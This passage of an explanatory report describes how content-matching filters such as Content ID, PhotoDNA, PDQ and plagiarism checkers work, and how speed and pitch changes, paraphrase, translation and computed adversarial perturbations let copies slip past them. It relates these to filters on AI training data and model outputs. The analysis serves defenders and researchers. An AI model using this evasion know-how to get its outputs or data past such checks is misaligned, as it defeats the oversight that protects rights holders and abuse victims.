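# Evasion of content-matching filters: the record in media fingerprinting and plagiarism detection, and what it predicts for AI training data and model outputs

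## How a content-matching filter works and where it can fail

A content-matching filter is software that compares new material with a set of known works and blocks, flags or removes anything similar enough to one of them. YouTube uses one, Content ID, to find copyrighted music and film in its users' videos. Online platforms use Microsoft's PhotoDNA to find known images of child sexual abuse, and universities use Turnitin to find copied passages in student work. Operators of these filters have dealt for some two decades with people who disguise copies to avoid detection. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have since adopted the same designs to keep particular texts and images out of training data, check user uploads, and stop models from reproducing protected works.

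Laundering here means changing a copy so that it keeps its value to the user but a filter no longer matches it. The difficulty depends on how the filter measures similarity.

### From upload to decision

A content-matching filter works in five steps: it builds a reference set, computes fingerprints, compares them, applies a threshold and acts on the result. For example, a platform might use one to keep out a photograph at its owner's request.

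The operator adds the photograph to the reference set, the collection of known works that the filter compares everything else against. Content ID lets copyright holders supply the works themselves (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, *Algorithmic content moderation*, 2020). Many operators keep only fingerprints and discard the originals, because fingerprints are short and because possessing some of the originals is a crime. But Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, knew of no way to move a database of fingerprints to a better algorithm without the original files (*Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology*, 2022).

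A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a work so that copies are quick to find. Ofcom gives a simplified example for images. The software turns the picture grey, shrinks it, lays a grid of five by five squares over it and averages the brightness of each square. A square brighter than the average of all squares gets a 1, a darker one a 0. Ofcom's sample picture yields this code of 25 bits:

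01000 01010 01010 01111 11011

Now a user uploads a copy with a small logo in one corner. Suppose its code comes out as:

01000 01010 01110 01111 11010

The comparison step counts the positions at which the two codes differ. This count is the Hamming distance, which for two codes x and y of k bits is

d(x, y) = |x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |xₖ − yₖ|

Here the distance is 2. The threshold is how similar two items must be to count as a match. If the operator has set it so that any distance of 3 or less counts, the copy matches.

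A threshold of 3 would be too high for so short a code. Of the 33.6 million possible 25-bit codes, 2,626 lie within a distance of 3 from any given one, or about one in 12,800. If pictures produced random bits, an unrelated photograph would match about 78 entries in a reference set of a million works. Practical image fingerprints are longer (64 bits in the simplest one that Ofcom describes), and at that length, with a proportional threshold, random codes almost never match. Real pictures do not produce random codes, however. Many have a bright sky over dark ground, and an algorithm that measures only brightness gives similar codes to pictures with large plain areas.

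The filter's last step is to act on a match. Gorwa and colleagues distinguish hard consequences, such as blocking and removal, from soft ones, such as flagging. Content ID lets the copyright holder choose between having the video taken down and collecting a share of its advertising revenue. Other operators have a person review a match before acting on it. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), which concern intimate images shared without consent, would have a provider review the first match against any fingerprint whose source image nobody has verified. They would allow swift removal for other matches if the provider has enough confidence in its technology. Measures that went before Parliament on 16 November 2026 extend matching against known child sexual abuse images to pornography sites. These sites can remove a match without anyone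 having to see it, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026).

Plagiarism software reports similar passages. In *Testing of Support Tools for Plagiarism Detection*, Foltýnek, Dlabolová and colleagues (2020) insist that a person must then judge whether the similarity amounts to plagiarism. This is an example of retrieve-then-judge, a design in which a search that takes little computation proposes possible matches and a careful reader, human or model, decides each one.

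### Four kinds of fingerprint

Exact hashing uses a cryptographic hash function, an algorithm that turns any file into a short, random-looking code. Changing a single pixel or character produces a completely different code. Files with the same code are therefore almost certainly identical, so false matches are extremely rare. Software vendors use exact hashing to let customers check that nobody has tampered with a download. It is nearly useless as a filter against people who disguise copies, because any edit defeats it.

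A perceptual hash, by contrast, is a fingerprint of an image that stays nearly the same when the image looks nearly the same. The term also applies to sound and video. Ofcom sorts the algorithms for images into three groups, which divide the picture into squares (as in the example above), decompose it into waves and keep the coarse ones, or run it through a neural network. They handle ordinary changes to a file well, such as conversion to another format or a modest loss of quality. Because they compare whole pictures, photographs of two different hamburgers in the same pose may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not.

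N-gram overlap is the usual method for text. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the filter counts how many runs two texts share. The Jaccard similarity turns the count into a number between 0 and 1. If A and B are the sets of n-grams in the two texts, then

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

that is, the number of n-grams in both sets divided by the number in either. Take n = 3 and the sentences "the committee approved the new budget on Friday" and "the committee approved the revised budget on Friday". Each has six runs of three words. They share three, and there are nine distinct runs in all, so J = 3/9, or about 0.33. One changed word in eight has removed two thirds of the similarity, because every run that contains the word changes with it. "On Friday members passed an updated spending plan" shares no run with either sentence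 and scores 0, though it reports the same event.

Learned embeddings are meant to close that gap. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a word, a passage or a picture, and it can be treated as a position in a space of many dimensions. Gorwa and colleagues describe how a network learns each word's position from the words that usually appear around it, so words of similar meaning end up close together. Networks for whole passages extend this idea, and a filter can then compare two texts by the distance or angle between their positions. A common measure is the cosine similarity, cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Paraphrases can score high even when they have no words in common, but so can two independent articles on the same subject, so no cosine threshold cleanly separates texts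 with a shared source from texts that only share a subject.

### Three ways to fail

A filter can miss a copy because the original work is not in its index. This can be fixed only by adding the work to the index, not by improving the fingerprint. Microsoft offers a service that checks the output of language models against known code. According to its documentation, the index stops at 6 April 2023, so the service cannot match later code on GitHub. Plagiarism software has the same limit. Foltýnek and colleagues describe a 2006 comparison in which three tools worked reasonably well when the source was online and failed when it did not exist in electronic form.

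A filter can also miss a copy of a listed work because somebody changed the copy past the threshold. In 2019 a gunman livestreamed the murder of worshippers at a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. Gorwa and colleagues report that within 24 hours users had tried to upload versions of the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times, some with watermarks or other edits, and Facebook had blocked about 1.2 million of them automatically. It is unknown how many of the rest got through because of edits. Facebook responded by adding fingerprints of about 800 versions to a database that it shared with other companies. Listing variants in this way works for as long as people keep reposting the same ones.

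The opposite error is a false match, in which the filter flags an unrelated item. Ofcom reproduces two unmanipulated photographs that look nothing alike but have the same hash under Apple's NeuralHash algorithm. A malicious user might also cause a false match deliberately, by getting an image into the reference set whose fingerprint matches that of an innocent picture, so that the filter removes the innocent one. A removal can be wrong even when the match is correct, because copyright law permits some quotation and parody, and a fingerprint contains no information about the purpose of a use.

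Two ratios summarise these errors. Write TP for the copies that the filter flags, FP for the false matches and FN for the missed matches, meaning the copies that the filter lets through. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of flagged items that are real copies, and recall is the share of real copies that the filter flags. Suppose users upload a million files, of which 1,000 are copies, and the filter flags 900 of the copies and 300 unrelated files. Recall is 900/1,000, or 90%, and precision is 900/1,200, or 75%. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Cretu and de Montjoye, 2021) defines the false positive rate as the probability that an unrelated item matches, which here is 300/999,000, or 0.03%. A quarter of the flags are still wrong because unrelated files outnumber copies by 999 to 1. If the filter uses a stricter threshold and flags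 700 copies and 20 unrelated files, precision rises to 97% and recall falls to 70%.

Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2019) argue in *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* that operators must tune copyright filters conservatively because most uploads to a platform match nothing in the reference set. Unlike a phone app that names songs, a copyright filter can't guess when it is unsure, because false matches stop people from posting their own work. But requiring a closer match also makes the filter easier to evade.

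Recall is also harder to measure than precision, because reviewers can check what a filter flags, but a missed match leaves no record. In its *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026), Ofcom therefore expects providers to also review undetected material found through user reports, complaints or sampling.

### Four kinds of laundering

Surface changes alter the file but leave the work recognisable. YouTube lists shifted pitch, altered colour and mirrored pictures among the manipulations it encounters; the equivalent in text is swapping a few words. Even a small change of this kind defeats an exact hash, so engineers design perceptual hashes to tolerate such changes, within limits. An operator can make the filter tolerate larger changes by loosening the matching threshold, but if the threshold is too loose, the filter begins, in YouTube's words,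 to "inaccurately sweep in similar works".

Re-expression keeps the substance of a work but changes its form, as when somebody paraphrases a chapter or other musicians record a song again. Fingerprints of the surface form then have little left to match, though how little depends on the medium. A new performance still follows the melody, and Content ID can find live recordings of a listed song, but a thorough paraphrase may keep no sequence of words from the original. The three plagiarism tools in the 2006 comparison failed on paraphrased text, and a 2016 test of three others found that they missed summaries.

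Translation goes further, replacing every word but keeping the meaning. It defeated the tools in both tests. A text that says the same thing as another in different words or another language is called a semantic duplicate. Of the four kinds of fingerprint, only embeddings can catch semantic duplicates, and they catch translations only if the network has learned to place both languages in one space.

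A copy may also pass unchanged if it arrives by a route that the filter does not cover. The measure in the Ofcom draft code applies to content that users communicate publicly, so it does not cover private messages. A developer who screens a collection of books before training a model may still take in their substance from websites that summarise them, or from text that another model wrote after training on them. Adjusting the threshold does not help in these cases, because the filter never makes the comparison.

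### What the evader knows

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attackers on machine-learning systems by their knowledge and capabilities. For content-matching filters, three levels of knowledge matter most. An evader who knows nothing about the filter can only guess at what change will work, and perceptual hashes perform best against ordinary edits. An evader who can see whether each upload is blocked can keep trying, but the operator also sees the attempts and can notice a run of near-copies from one account and respond. An evader who has the algorithm can test changes in private, as often as needed, and upload only a version that already falls outside the matching threshold.

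*Double Down on Defense* (2026) reports attacks on eight image hashes. Against the unprotected versions, attackers who knew the algorithm succeeded up to 100% of the time for most hashes and settings. Attackers with black-box access, who could observe only inputs and outputs, succeeded in 20.6% of cases on average. Keeping the algorithm secret is therefore a partial defence, and a fragile one. Ofcom points out that anybody who can choose the inputs and watch the outputs may infer the hidden settings, and that a filter installed on users' own devices gives them a copy of the algorithm to take apart. Publishing the algorithm could also reduce accidental errors by allowing outside scrutiny.

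An uploaded file reaches the filter exactly as the uploader made it, as Saadatpanah and colleagues observe, so even very subtle changes are preserved. By contrast, someone who doctors a road sign to fool a camera needs a change that works at different distances and angles and in different weather.

### Where AI developers place filters

AI developers run matching filters at three points. Before training, they remove listed material from the data. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that the company removes abuse images at this stage. Developers also remove benchmark questions and answers, a step called decontamination, so that test scores stay meaningful. When users upload files, OpenAI checks them against fingerprints from its own safety team and from Thorn, an organisation that builds child-protection technology. Before the user sees a model's answer,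 filters compare it with protected works. Microsoft sets limits of 200 characters for text from news articles and 11 words for song lyrics.

How much an evader learns about the filter depends on where it is applied. A user whose upload is refused learns something from the refusal, and so does a user whose request for lyrics returns nothing. The author of a web page that ends up in training data normally gets no response. Copies are also often altered by people or systems that aren't trying to evade a filter. Websites paraphrase one another, students post exam questions from memory, and a language model can reword a passage it has absorbed without being asked to disguise it. The filter misses these copies just as it misses deliberately disguised ones.

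### Matching and classification

Content matching requires a known original. Classification instead assigns new material to a category, such as spam or hate speech, using patterns learned from many labelled examples. Gorwa and colleagues contrast checking whether two files show the same image with judging whether a file is spam. Companies that fight child abuse imagery need both methods. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for outside developers, recommends hash lists for known images and classifiers for new ones.

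A developer who wants to keep a dangerous subject out of a model, rather than a particular book, has no reference set to match against. Laundering then loses its plain meaning, because there is no original to disguise. A matching filter treats a fresh account of the subject in the writer's own words as new material, while a classifier treats it as forbidden. A reviewer can settle a disputed match by comparing the two works, if the operator has kept the original, but a disputed classification depends on what the category should include.

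The boundary between a copy and a similar item is not sharp. Gorwa and colleagues point to photographs taken milliseconds apart, which are different images that a matching system should treat as the same. Embeddings make the boundary even less clear. With a strict threshold, a filter that uses them flags rewritten copies of a listed text, but as the threshold loosens it also flags more and more other writing on the same subject.

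## Sound and video fingerprints and the disguises used on upload platforms

Filters for sound and video check whether fragments of an upload resemble fragments of a known recording in the same order and at the same spacing. Individual fragments may resemble each other by chance, but they rarely line up this way unless one recording comes from the other.

### From recording to fingerprint

Most companies keep their audio filters secret because so much money depends on them. One of the few widely used designs that is public is that of Shazam, a phone app that names songs, whose developers described it in 2003. In Saadatpanah and colleagues' summary of the requirements, a fingerprint should have many pieces, each computed from a short stretch of sound, so that a brief clip can match part of a song. The pieces should come out nearly the same wherever the clip begins, and software should be able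 to recover them from a degraded copy.

The software first computes a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each frequency is at each moment. It cuts the recording into short overlapping slices and calculates for each one

X(m, k) = Σ w(n) · x(m + n) · e^(−2πikn/N), summed over n = 0, 1, …, N − 1

Here x is the recording as a list of samples, m is the sample where the slice starts, N is the number of samples in the slice, and w is a weight that fades the slice in and out. The size of X(m, k) is the loudness of frequency number k in that slice. At the compact disc rate of 44,100 samples per second, a slice of 4,096 samples lasts about 0.09 seconds and separates frequencies about 11 hertz apart. Longer slices separate frequencies more finely but blur the timing.

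A full spectrogram is bulky, and slight noise changes it everywhere, so the software keeps only the peaks, the points louder than all their neighbours within a certain distance. Turning the volume up or down leaves every peak where it was. Background noise adds a little energy at many frequencies but seldom rises above the loudest ones. When two sounds play together, the mixture has roughly the peaks of both, so somebody talking over a song leaves many of the song's peaks in place.

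A single peak identifies very little because the same frequency occurs many times in a song. Fingerprinting systems commonly combine peaks in pairs and record each pair's two frequencies and the time between them. With 512 distinguishable frequencies and 64 possible gaps, there are about 16.8 million possible codes, so a code from one song seldom turns up in another.

Pairs of peaks are more fragile than single peaks. If each peak has a 70% chance of surviving damage, both peaks of a pair survive only 49% of the time. Pairing every peak with several neighbours makes up for this. With five neighbours, the chance that a peak survives together with at least one of them is 0.7 × (1 − 0.3⁵), or almost 70%, but this requires storing five times as many codes.

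The operator keeps the codes of all reference songs in an index that lists, for each code, the songs that contain it and the times at which it occurs. The filter looks up each code from an upload in this index, so it doesn't have to compare the upload with every song.

### Confirming a match by alignment

Looking up the codes produces many accidental hits. To sort them out, the filter subtracts the time of each code in the upload from its time in the reference song. If the upload is an excerpt that begins one minute into the song, the difference is 60 seconds for every genuine hit. Accidental hits give differences that have nothing to do with one another. In this invented example, four codes from an upload occur both in song A, its true source, and in an unrelated song B:

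| Time in upload (s) | Time in song A (s) | Difference (s) | Time in song B (s) | Difference (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 61.0 | 60.0 | 13.3 | 12.3 |
| 2.5 | 62.5 | 60.0 | 90.6 | 88.1 |
| 4.0 | 64.0 | 60.0 | 45.7 | 41.7 |
| 7.2 | 67.2 | 60.0 | 137.6 | 130.4 |

The filter counts how many hits share the same difference and declares a match if the count exceeds a threshold.

Requiring matching codes to line up in time makes false matches rare, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an upload yields 200 codes, and 20 of them happen to occur in an unrelated song of 200 seconds. For each hit, the filter takes the difference between the code's time in the upload and its time in the song, and sorts these differences into about 2,000 slots of a tenth of a second. If the hits were random, the chance that five or more would fall in the same slot would be about one in a billion. With a million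 such songs in the reference set, a threshold of five hits in one slot would produce one false match in about 1,000 uploads. A real copy that had lost 90% of its codes to noise would still put its remaining 20 hits in one slot and pass the threshold.

Real music is less random than the calculation assumes. Songs repeat themselves, and two tracks built on the same drum loop share a stretch that lines up perfectly, so operators need a higher threshold than the calculation suggests. But the margin is large, so the design still works despite compression, background noise and clips cut from the middle of a song. It works less well on very short excerpts, which yield few codes. YouTube lists "fleeting use" of a work, along with deliberate evasion, among the reasons Content ID fails to identify a match.

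### Changes of speed and pitch

Playing a song faster defeats this basic design at both stages. In a copy that runs 25% faster, two peaks at 440 and 660 hertz, two seconds apart, move to 550 and 825 hertz, 1.6 seconds apart. That produces a different code, so the lookup fails. Any codes that survive no longer line up. If the copy runs s times as fast as the original and the excerpt starts t₀ seconds into the song, the moment t seconds into the upload corresponds to t₀ + s·t seconds into the song. The difference between the two times, t₀ + (s − 1)·t, grows as the upload plays. After 30 seconds at 25% extra speed it has grown by 7.5 seconds, so hits that would have fallen in one slot are spread over 75.

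Editing software can also raise the pitch without changing the tempo, which alters only the frequencies, or change the tempo without changing the pitch, which alters only the time gaps.

A filter can tolerate such transformations if it records quantities that a uniform change leaves intact. In the example, the ratio of the two frequencies is 1.5 before and after. With a third peak, the ratio of one gap to the next is also constant. The filter can also search for the upload at several speeds. Alignment still works if the filter looks for differences that grow steadily instead of staying constant, because accidental hits don't produce that pattern either. But ratios hold less information than the frequencies themselves, so unrelated songs share more of them, and a search at ten speeds takes about ten times the computation.

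### How video matching differs

A filter can match both a video's soundtrack and its pictures. The simplest way to match the pictures is to treat them as a series of photographs. The software computes an image fingerprint for each sampled frame, looks these fingerprints up in the reference set, and checks that the matching frames come in the right order and at the right spacing.

Alignment helps less against disguises of the picture. Noise in a recording damages some peaks, but the rest still line up. Mirroring a film or putting a border around it changes every frame in the same way, and if the image fingerprint can't tolerate that change, there are no matching frames left to align. Besides the mirroring and colour shifts already mentioned, YouTube's examples of the disguises it sees include borders around the picture, altered proportions and light effects. A filter that also checks the soundtrack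 may still catch such a copy, unless the uploader has changed the sound as well.

In a 2018 method by Saviaga and Toxtli, described by Saadatpanah and colleagues, a neural network recognises the objects in a scene and the fingerprint records the order in which they enter and leave, so the filter does not compare whole frames. It worked well on clean video. Another approach trains a network on copies with borders, noise or mirroring so that it learns to ignore these changes. Saadatpanah and colleagues argue that neither would withstand an expert attack. Their reasons are that other researchers had already made object detectors report objects that were not there, and that training on common distortions does not protect against a change computed to defeat the network. They did not test their argument on a video filter.

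### Content ID and the 2019 attack

YouTube built Content ID nearly 20 years ago (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). By 2018 the company had spent more than $100 million on the system, which had earned copyright holders more than $3 billion. Automated detection accounted for over 99% of Content ID claims in the second half of 2023, but that share excludes copies that neither the software nor a copyright holder noticed.

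In 2019, Saadatpanah and colleagues tested how well such a system withstands attempts to evade it by people who understand fingerprinting. They could not see inside Content ID, so they built a simple peak-based fingerprint as a stand-in. They took 30-second clips from two hit songs, by Stevie Wonder and Kesha, and computed alterations that would mislead the stand-in, hoping these would also mislead real systems. They then submitted the altered clips to Content ID and to AudioTag, a free service that identifies songs.

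The researchers knew exactly how the stand-in worked, and they removed almost all of the fingerprint it relied on with changes that listeners could not notice. Altered clips also got past AudioTag with small changes that were hard to hear. Content ID missed the clips only after the researchers made the changes much larger. Listeners could still recognise the songs in these versions at once, but the damage was quite noticeable.

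Plain random noise had to be about four times as strong as the computed alteration to get past AudioTag, and about three times as strong to get past Content ID. Both systems therefore handled accidental damage much better than deliberate damage of the same size, and published tests of image hashes show the same pattern.

Two songs are too few to estimate how often such an attack would succeed. The researchers told the affected companies before publishing, and YouTube has had seven years to change Content ID since. They also wrote that none of them was an expert in audio and that better attacks were likely. But their results suggest that secrecy and a stronger design together forced the attacker to make the songs unpleasant to hear, which defeats the purpose for an uploader who wants listeners.

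### Many people making variants at once

Many people uploaded copies of the Christchurch video in 2019. By Facebook's figures, its filter stopped at most 80% of the copies in the first 24 hours, and the true share may be lower because Facebook could count only the copies it found. Probably few of the uploaders knew anything about fingerprints. But when so many people save, crop, re-record and label the same video, some of the altered copies will fall outside the filter's matching threshold, and other people then share the versions that got through.

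The crowd of uploaders also made the variants easier to list. Facebook listed 800 versions and counted 1.5 million attempted uploads, or about 1,900 per version. If those 800 covered most of what was circulating, nearly everyone was reposting a version someone else had made. Each version Facebook added to the reference set could therefore stop hundreds or thousands of later uploads. Facebook also shared the fingerprints, so other companies could block the same versions without having to find them first. Its totals cover the whole day, so they do not show how much the blocked share rose as the list grew.

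YouTube uses removals in a similar way. A copyright holder who has a video taken down can ask the company to try to block further copies. YouTube says this stopped over four million uploads in the second half of 2023. Re-uploading the removed file or a lightly edited copy now fails, but an uploader who makes a new, heavier edit each time may succeed.

### Sped-up songs and the matching industry

Changes to speed and pitch are by far the most common alterations to music on these platforms, and many of the people who make them aren't trying to evade filters. Audible Magic, which sells audio matching to platforms, traces the practice to DJ Screw, who slowed down hip-hop records, and to the nightcore style of the 2000s, which sped up dance music. Radio stations have played records slightly fast since at least the 1950s to fit in more songs and advertisements. One user posted a Weezer track a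 semitone higher so that guitarists could play along without retuning. Sped-up versions became so popular on TikTok that record labels began to release official ones.

Audible Magic adds that some uploaders have changed songs just enough to pass the automatic filters, but too little for the average listener to notice. A filter can't distinguish these uploaders from the fans, because both may change the sound in the same way. It can only identify the song, and the platform or the copyright holder then decides what to do.

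The company says its standard system is designed to handle changes of pitch and speed of a few percent, and that a separate service, Broad Spectrum, identifies larger ones. It reports that up to half of the music on user-upload platforms has an altered pitch or tempo. Most of the changes are small, but a significant number reach 20% or more, and about four in five of the larger changes are speed-ups. These figures come from an article advertising the company's product, and they count only what its own system recognised. Even if the true share were half as large, a filter that tolerated no change of speed would miss a lot of music.

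By 2024 record labels had turned altered recordings into a commercial dispute. Music Business Worldwide's *On… DistroKid, Trefuego, modified audio* recounts how its author, a trade journalist, published a list of altered tracks found on TikTok, mainly sped-up samples of recordings owned by Universal Music Group, the largest record company. All of them disappeared within 48 hours. TikTok could evidently remove such tracks quickly once somebody pointed them out, but it had difficulty finding them.

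In April 2026 SoundOn, a TikTok subsidiary that delivers musicians' recordings to streaming services, began using a tool from the matching firm ACRCloud that is intended to recognise tracks "significantly altered" by changes of speed or pitch. Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok’s distro service SoundOn cracks down on manipulated audio via ACRCloud partnership* reports that SoundOn runs the tool before a track reaches Spotify, Apple Music or other services. A person reviews difficult cases. ACRCloud's announcement gives no detection rate or false-match rate, so outsiders don't know how accurate the tool is on real uploads. Trade news that month also covered a service from Musixmatch, a lyrics company, that fingerprints the words of songs. The words stay the same when somebody changes a recording's speed or pitch, and even when somebody else sings them.

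### Universal's suits against distributors

Musicians without a record label usually reach streaming services through a distributor, which delivers their recordings to Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube and others and passes on the royalties. Two lawsuits by Universal accuse distributors of delivering altered copies of its recordings in large numbers. No court has ruled on whether either set of allegations is true.

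In November 2024 Universal and two smaller music companies, ABKCO and Concord, sued the French distributor Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore in New York for at least $500 million. Universal's *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2024) accuses Believe of growing by "operating as a hub for the distribution of infringing copies". Many of the tracks it cited were openly labelled "sped up" or "remixed". Others appeared under misspelled names such as "Kendrik Laamar" and "Llady Gaga", according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG sues Believe and TuneCore for $500 million, alleging ‘industrial-scale copyright infringement’*. Misspelling an artist's name defeats a search for that name but has no effect on an audio fingerprint.

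The plaintiffs also alleged that Believe had used Content ID to claim ownership of recordings that belonged to others, and had collected money from videos that used them. A filter relies on its reference works being supplied by their owners, so better matching cannot correct a false claim of ownership. The plaintiffs further alleged that when Believe lost an ownership dispute on YouTube, it kept delivering the same track to Spotify and Apple Music.

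Believe said it "strongly refute[d]" the claims. In late December 2025 the parties asked the court to pause the case for settlement talks, as Bloomberg Law's *Universal Music Ends Copyright Suit Against French Label Believe* (2026) reports. They settled, and on 3 April 2026 they filed to dismiss the case with prejudice, which bars the plaintiffs from bringing the same claims again. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Believe settle lawsuit that alleged ‘industrial-scale’ copyright infringement* reports that the parties did not disclose the financial terms.

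Universal sued DistroKid, a New York distributor that says it delivers about 40% of all new music, in a federal court in Delaware on 15 September 2026. The infringement claims concern copies. Universal says it has found nearly 2,000 infringing recordings so far and lists 1,000 of them (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Universal Music Group verklagt DistroKid*). They include sped-up and slowed-down versions and long mixes that contain unlicensed excerpts. Universal also describes uploads that carried the standard identification code of somebody else's legitimate recording. Most of the attention went instead to the accusation that DistroKid floods streaming services with undisclosed AI-generated music, which *UMG Sues DistroKid For Alleged AI 'Slop' and Copyright Theft* (Houghton, 2026) puts first among the allegations.

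According to the complaint, YouTube, Meta and TikTok regularly notify DistroKid of ownership conflicts, and DistroKid has sometimes responded by giving up its claim on the platform that notified it but leaving the track on other services. It allegedly does this because it has no checking system of its own for those services. If that is true, a match on one platform did not remove the copies from the others.

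On 4 December 2026, DistroKid asked the court to dismiss Universal Music's suit. It calls the claim that it lacks adequate filtering "flat-out wrong" (Boles, 2026, *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit*). The company argues that Universal has pointed to five instances, among tens of millions of recordings, in which DistroKid kept distributing tracks that streaming services had not flagged. It also says it charges a flat fee, so it earns nothing extra when a customer uploads more. The next briefs are due on 15 January and 5 February 2027.

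Universal's figures don't establish how widespread altered copies are, because its lawyers chose the examples and 2,000 recordings are a tiny fraction of what DistroKid delivers. DistroKid's count of five is no better, because it covers only cases where Universal could show that the company had carried on.

### From recordings to voices

AI software can now produce a new recording in a famous singer's voice without altering an existing one, so a peak-based fingerprint has no original to match.

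On 4 December 2026 YouTube began introducing a tool that, according to Diab, scans the site for AI-generated content simulating a participating artist's singing voice. The artist can then request removal or leave the content up, Diab explains. The tool extends an existing one that looks for AI-generated videos of artists' faces.

Audio filters lose their strongest check now that the reference is a voice, because no moment in the imitation corresponds to a moment in an original that the filter could align it with. The tool must instead determine whether two performances of different songs sound like the same person, and whether software produced one of them. Some human singers sound alike, and an artist's own new recordings resemble that artist's voice more closely than any imitation does. As Diab describes it, the tool does not cover human impersonators.

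Two features should limit the damage from mistakes. The tool looks only for the voices of artists who have opted in, which keeps the reference set small, and the artist decides what to do about each match. However, Boles (2026), in *YouTube cuts fully AI music from subscription payouts*, found no performance figures in the coverage of the launch.

### Designs that held up

Fingerprints confirmed by alignment have lasted longest. ACRCloud's 2026 tool for altered recordings still relies on audio fingerprinting, more than twenty years after Shazam's developers published their method. Fingerprinting that tolerates changes of speed and pitch is now a standard product, and a TikTok subsidiary has used it on recordings before release, but the evidence for its accuracy comes from the companies that sell it. The public evidence is better for growing reference sets, because YouTube's filter could not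 have caught the four million re-uploads it blocked until somebody reported the original videos.

Control over who gets paid changes what an uploader gains from evasion. When Content ID finds a song in a fan's video, the copyright holder can take the advertising revenue and let the video stay. The fan then has little reason to disguise the song, and somebody who uploads it for money earns nothing. Flynn (2026) reports in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* that artists can't yet earn money from the imitations the voice tool finds. They can only have an imitation removed or tolerate it, so for now the tool lacks the revenue option that made Content ID attractive to both copyright holders and uploaders.

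Platforms have also put financial pressure on the companies that supply altered tracks. In October 2024 TikTok ended licensing talks with Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels and distributors, and cited the volume of sped-up and manipulated recordings that some of its members uploaded. More than 500 members then had to sign with TikTok directly or lose their income from the platform. SoundOn requires photo identification from uploaders, which makes it harder for them to return under a new name after a match. On 14 September 2026 the three largest record companies, the industry federation IFPI and a group of distributors launched the Streaming Integrity Initiative, which DistroKid did not join. Its members promise to verify customers' identities and their rights to the music before delivering it.

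However, payment rules give uploaders something new to evade. YouTube is now excluding fully AI-generated tracks from subscription revenue, although they can still earn advertising revenue. Boles points out that an uploader could add a human vocal or a sampled instrument to make a track qualify for subscription revenue. Fingerprints cannot enforce this rule because it depends on how a track was made, and they only detect copied material.

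Control over payment also does not deter people who don't want money. The people who spread the Christchurch video were not seeking royalties, so Facebook had to find the new versions and list them.

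## Image hashes and what is lost when the algorithm leaks

A filter for still images relies on one or a few fingerprints per picture and a threshold. Because a photograph has no timeline, the filter can't confirm a match by checking that many fragments line up in order. Someone who knows how the fingerprint works therefore knows most of how the filter works.

### From picture to bits

PDQ is an image hash that Facebook, now Meta, released as open-source software in 2019. It turns any picture into 256 bits. Ofcom's simplified example averaged the brightness of squares, whereas PDQ describes the picture as a sum of waves. The software converts the picture to grey, shrinks it to a square of N by N pixels and computes a weight for each wave with the discrete cosine transform:

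F(u, v) = Σ f(x, y) · cos[π(2x + 1)u / 2N] · cos[π(2y + 1)v / 2N], summed over x, y = 0, 1, …, N − 1

Here f(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel at (x, y), and u and v are the numbers of half-waves that fit across and down the picture. Small u and v describe broad patterns, such as a bright sky over dark ground, and large values describe fine texture. PDQ keeps the weights of 256 broad waves and writes a 1 for each weight above the median and a 0 for the others.

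The software uses broad waves rather than fine ones because a bit that depends on a broad wave is much less likely to flip when the image is compressed. Suppose a row of four pixels has brightness 10, 20, 60 and 70. The broadest wave (u = 1) has a weight of −70.7 and the finest (u = 3) a weight of 14.0. If compression changes the pixels to 12, 19, 61 and 68, the broad weight changes by 4%, to −67.8, and the fine one by 24%, to 17.4.

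Every perceptual hash changes gradually as the picture changes. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* points out that this leaves room for an altered version that looks the same to a person but falls outside the matching threshold.

### Detectors that learn what a copy looks like

A learned copy detector replaces the hand-chosen waves with a neural network. Nobody has to label its training pictures. Software edits each picture at random, and the training rewards the network for giving the original and the edited version similar embeddings. A common way to score this is

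L = −log [ e^(s₊/τ) / Σ e^(sⱼ/τ) ]

where s₊ is the cosine similarity between a picture and its own altered version, the sum runs over that version and a batch of unrelated pictures, and τ is a constant. Take τ = 0.1 and two unrelated pictures. If the true copy has a similarity of 0.5 and the others 0.4 and 0.3, the loss is 0.41. If training moves these values to 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.003. The network learns to ignore the edits that it met in training, so its tolerance depends on how well the engineers guessed what users would do.

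Lu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection*, distinguish two forms of detector. A descriptor turns each image into a list of numbers in advance, and the filter compares the lists. A matcher examines two images together and decides whether one copies the other. Matchers are usually more accurate, but they must run once for every pair, so a platform with millions of reference images can use one only on the candidates returned by a quicker search, which is again the retrieve-then-judge design.

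### The 2021 Image Similarity Challenge

Facebook ran a public competition in 2021 to test such detectors on altered copies. In *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge*, Douze, Tolias and colleagues (2021) explain that many computer-vision researchers considered copy detection solved, and that the companies using it published little to keep their techniques obscure. Outsiders therefore had few ways to check whether it worked at scale against people who disguise copies.

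Entrants received a million reference images and another million for training. They had to find which of 50,000 query images were made from a reference image, and 10,000 were. Software had altered about 60% of the copies, and eleven human editors, told to make the task very difficult, had altered the other 40%. The organisers adjusted the difficulty until existing methods scored between 10% and 40%. For the final, they released new queries that included kinds of alteration the entrants had not seen.

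The score was micro-average precision. Each entrant submitted suspected pairs with a confidence for each, and the organisers sorted all of them into one list and calculated

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) · Pₙ

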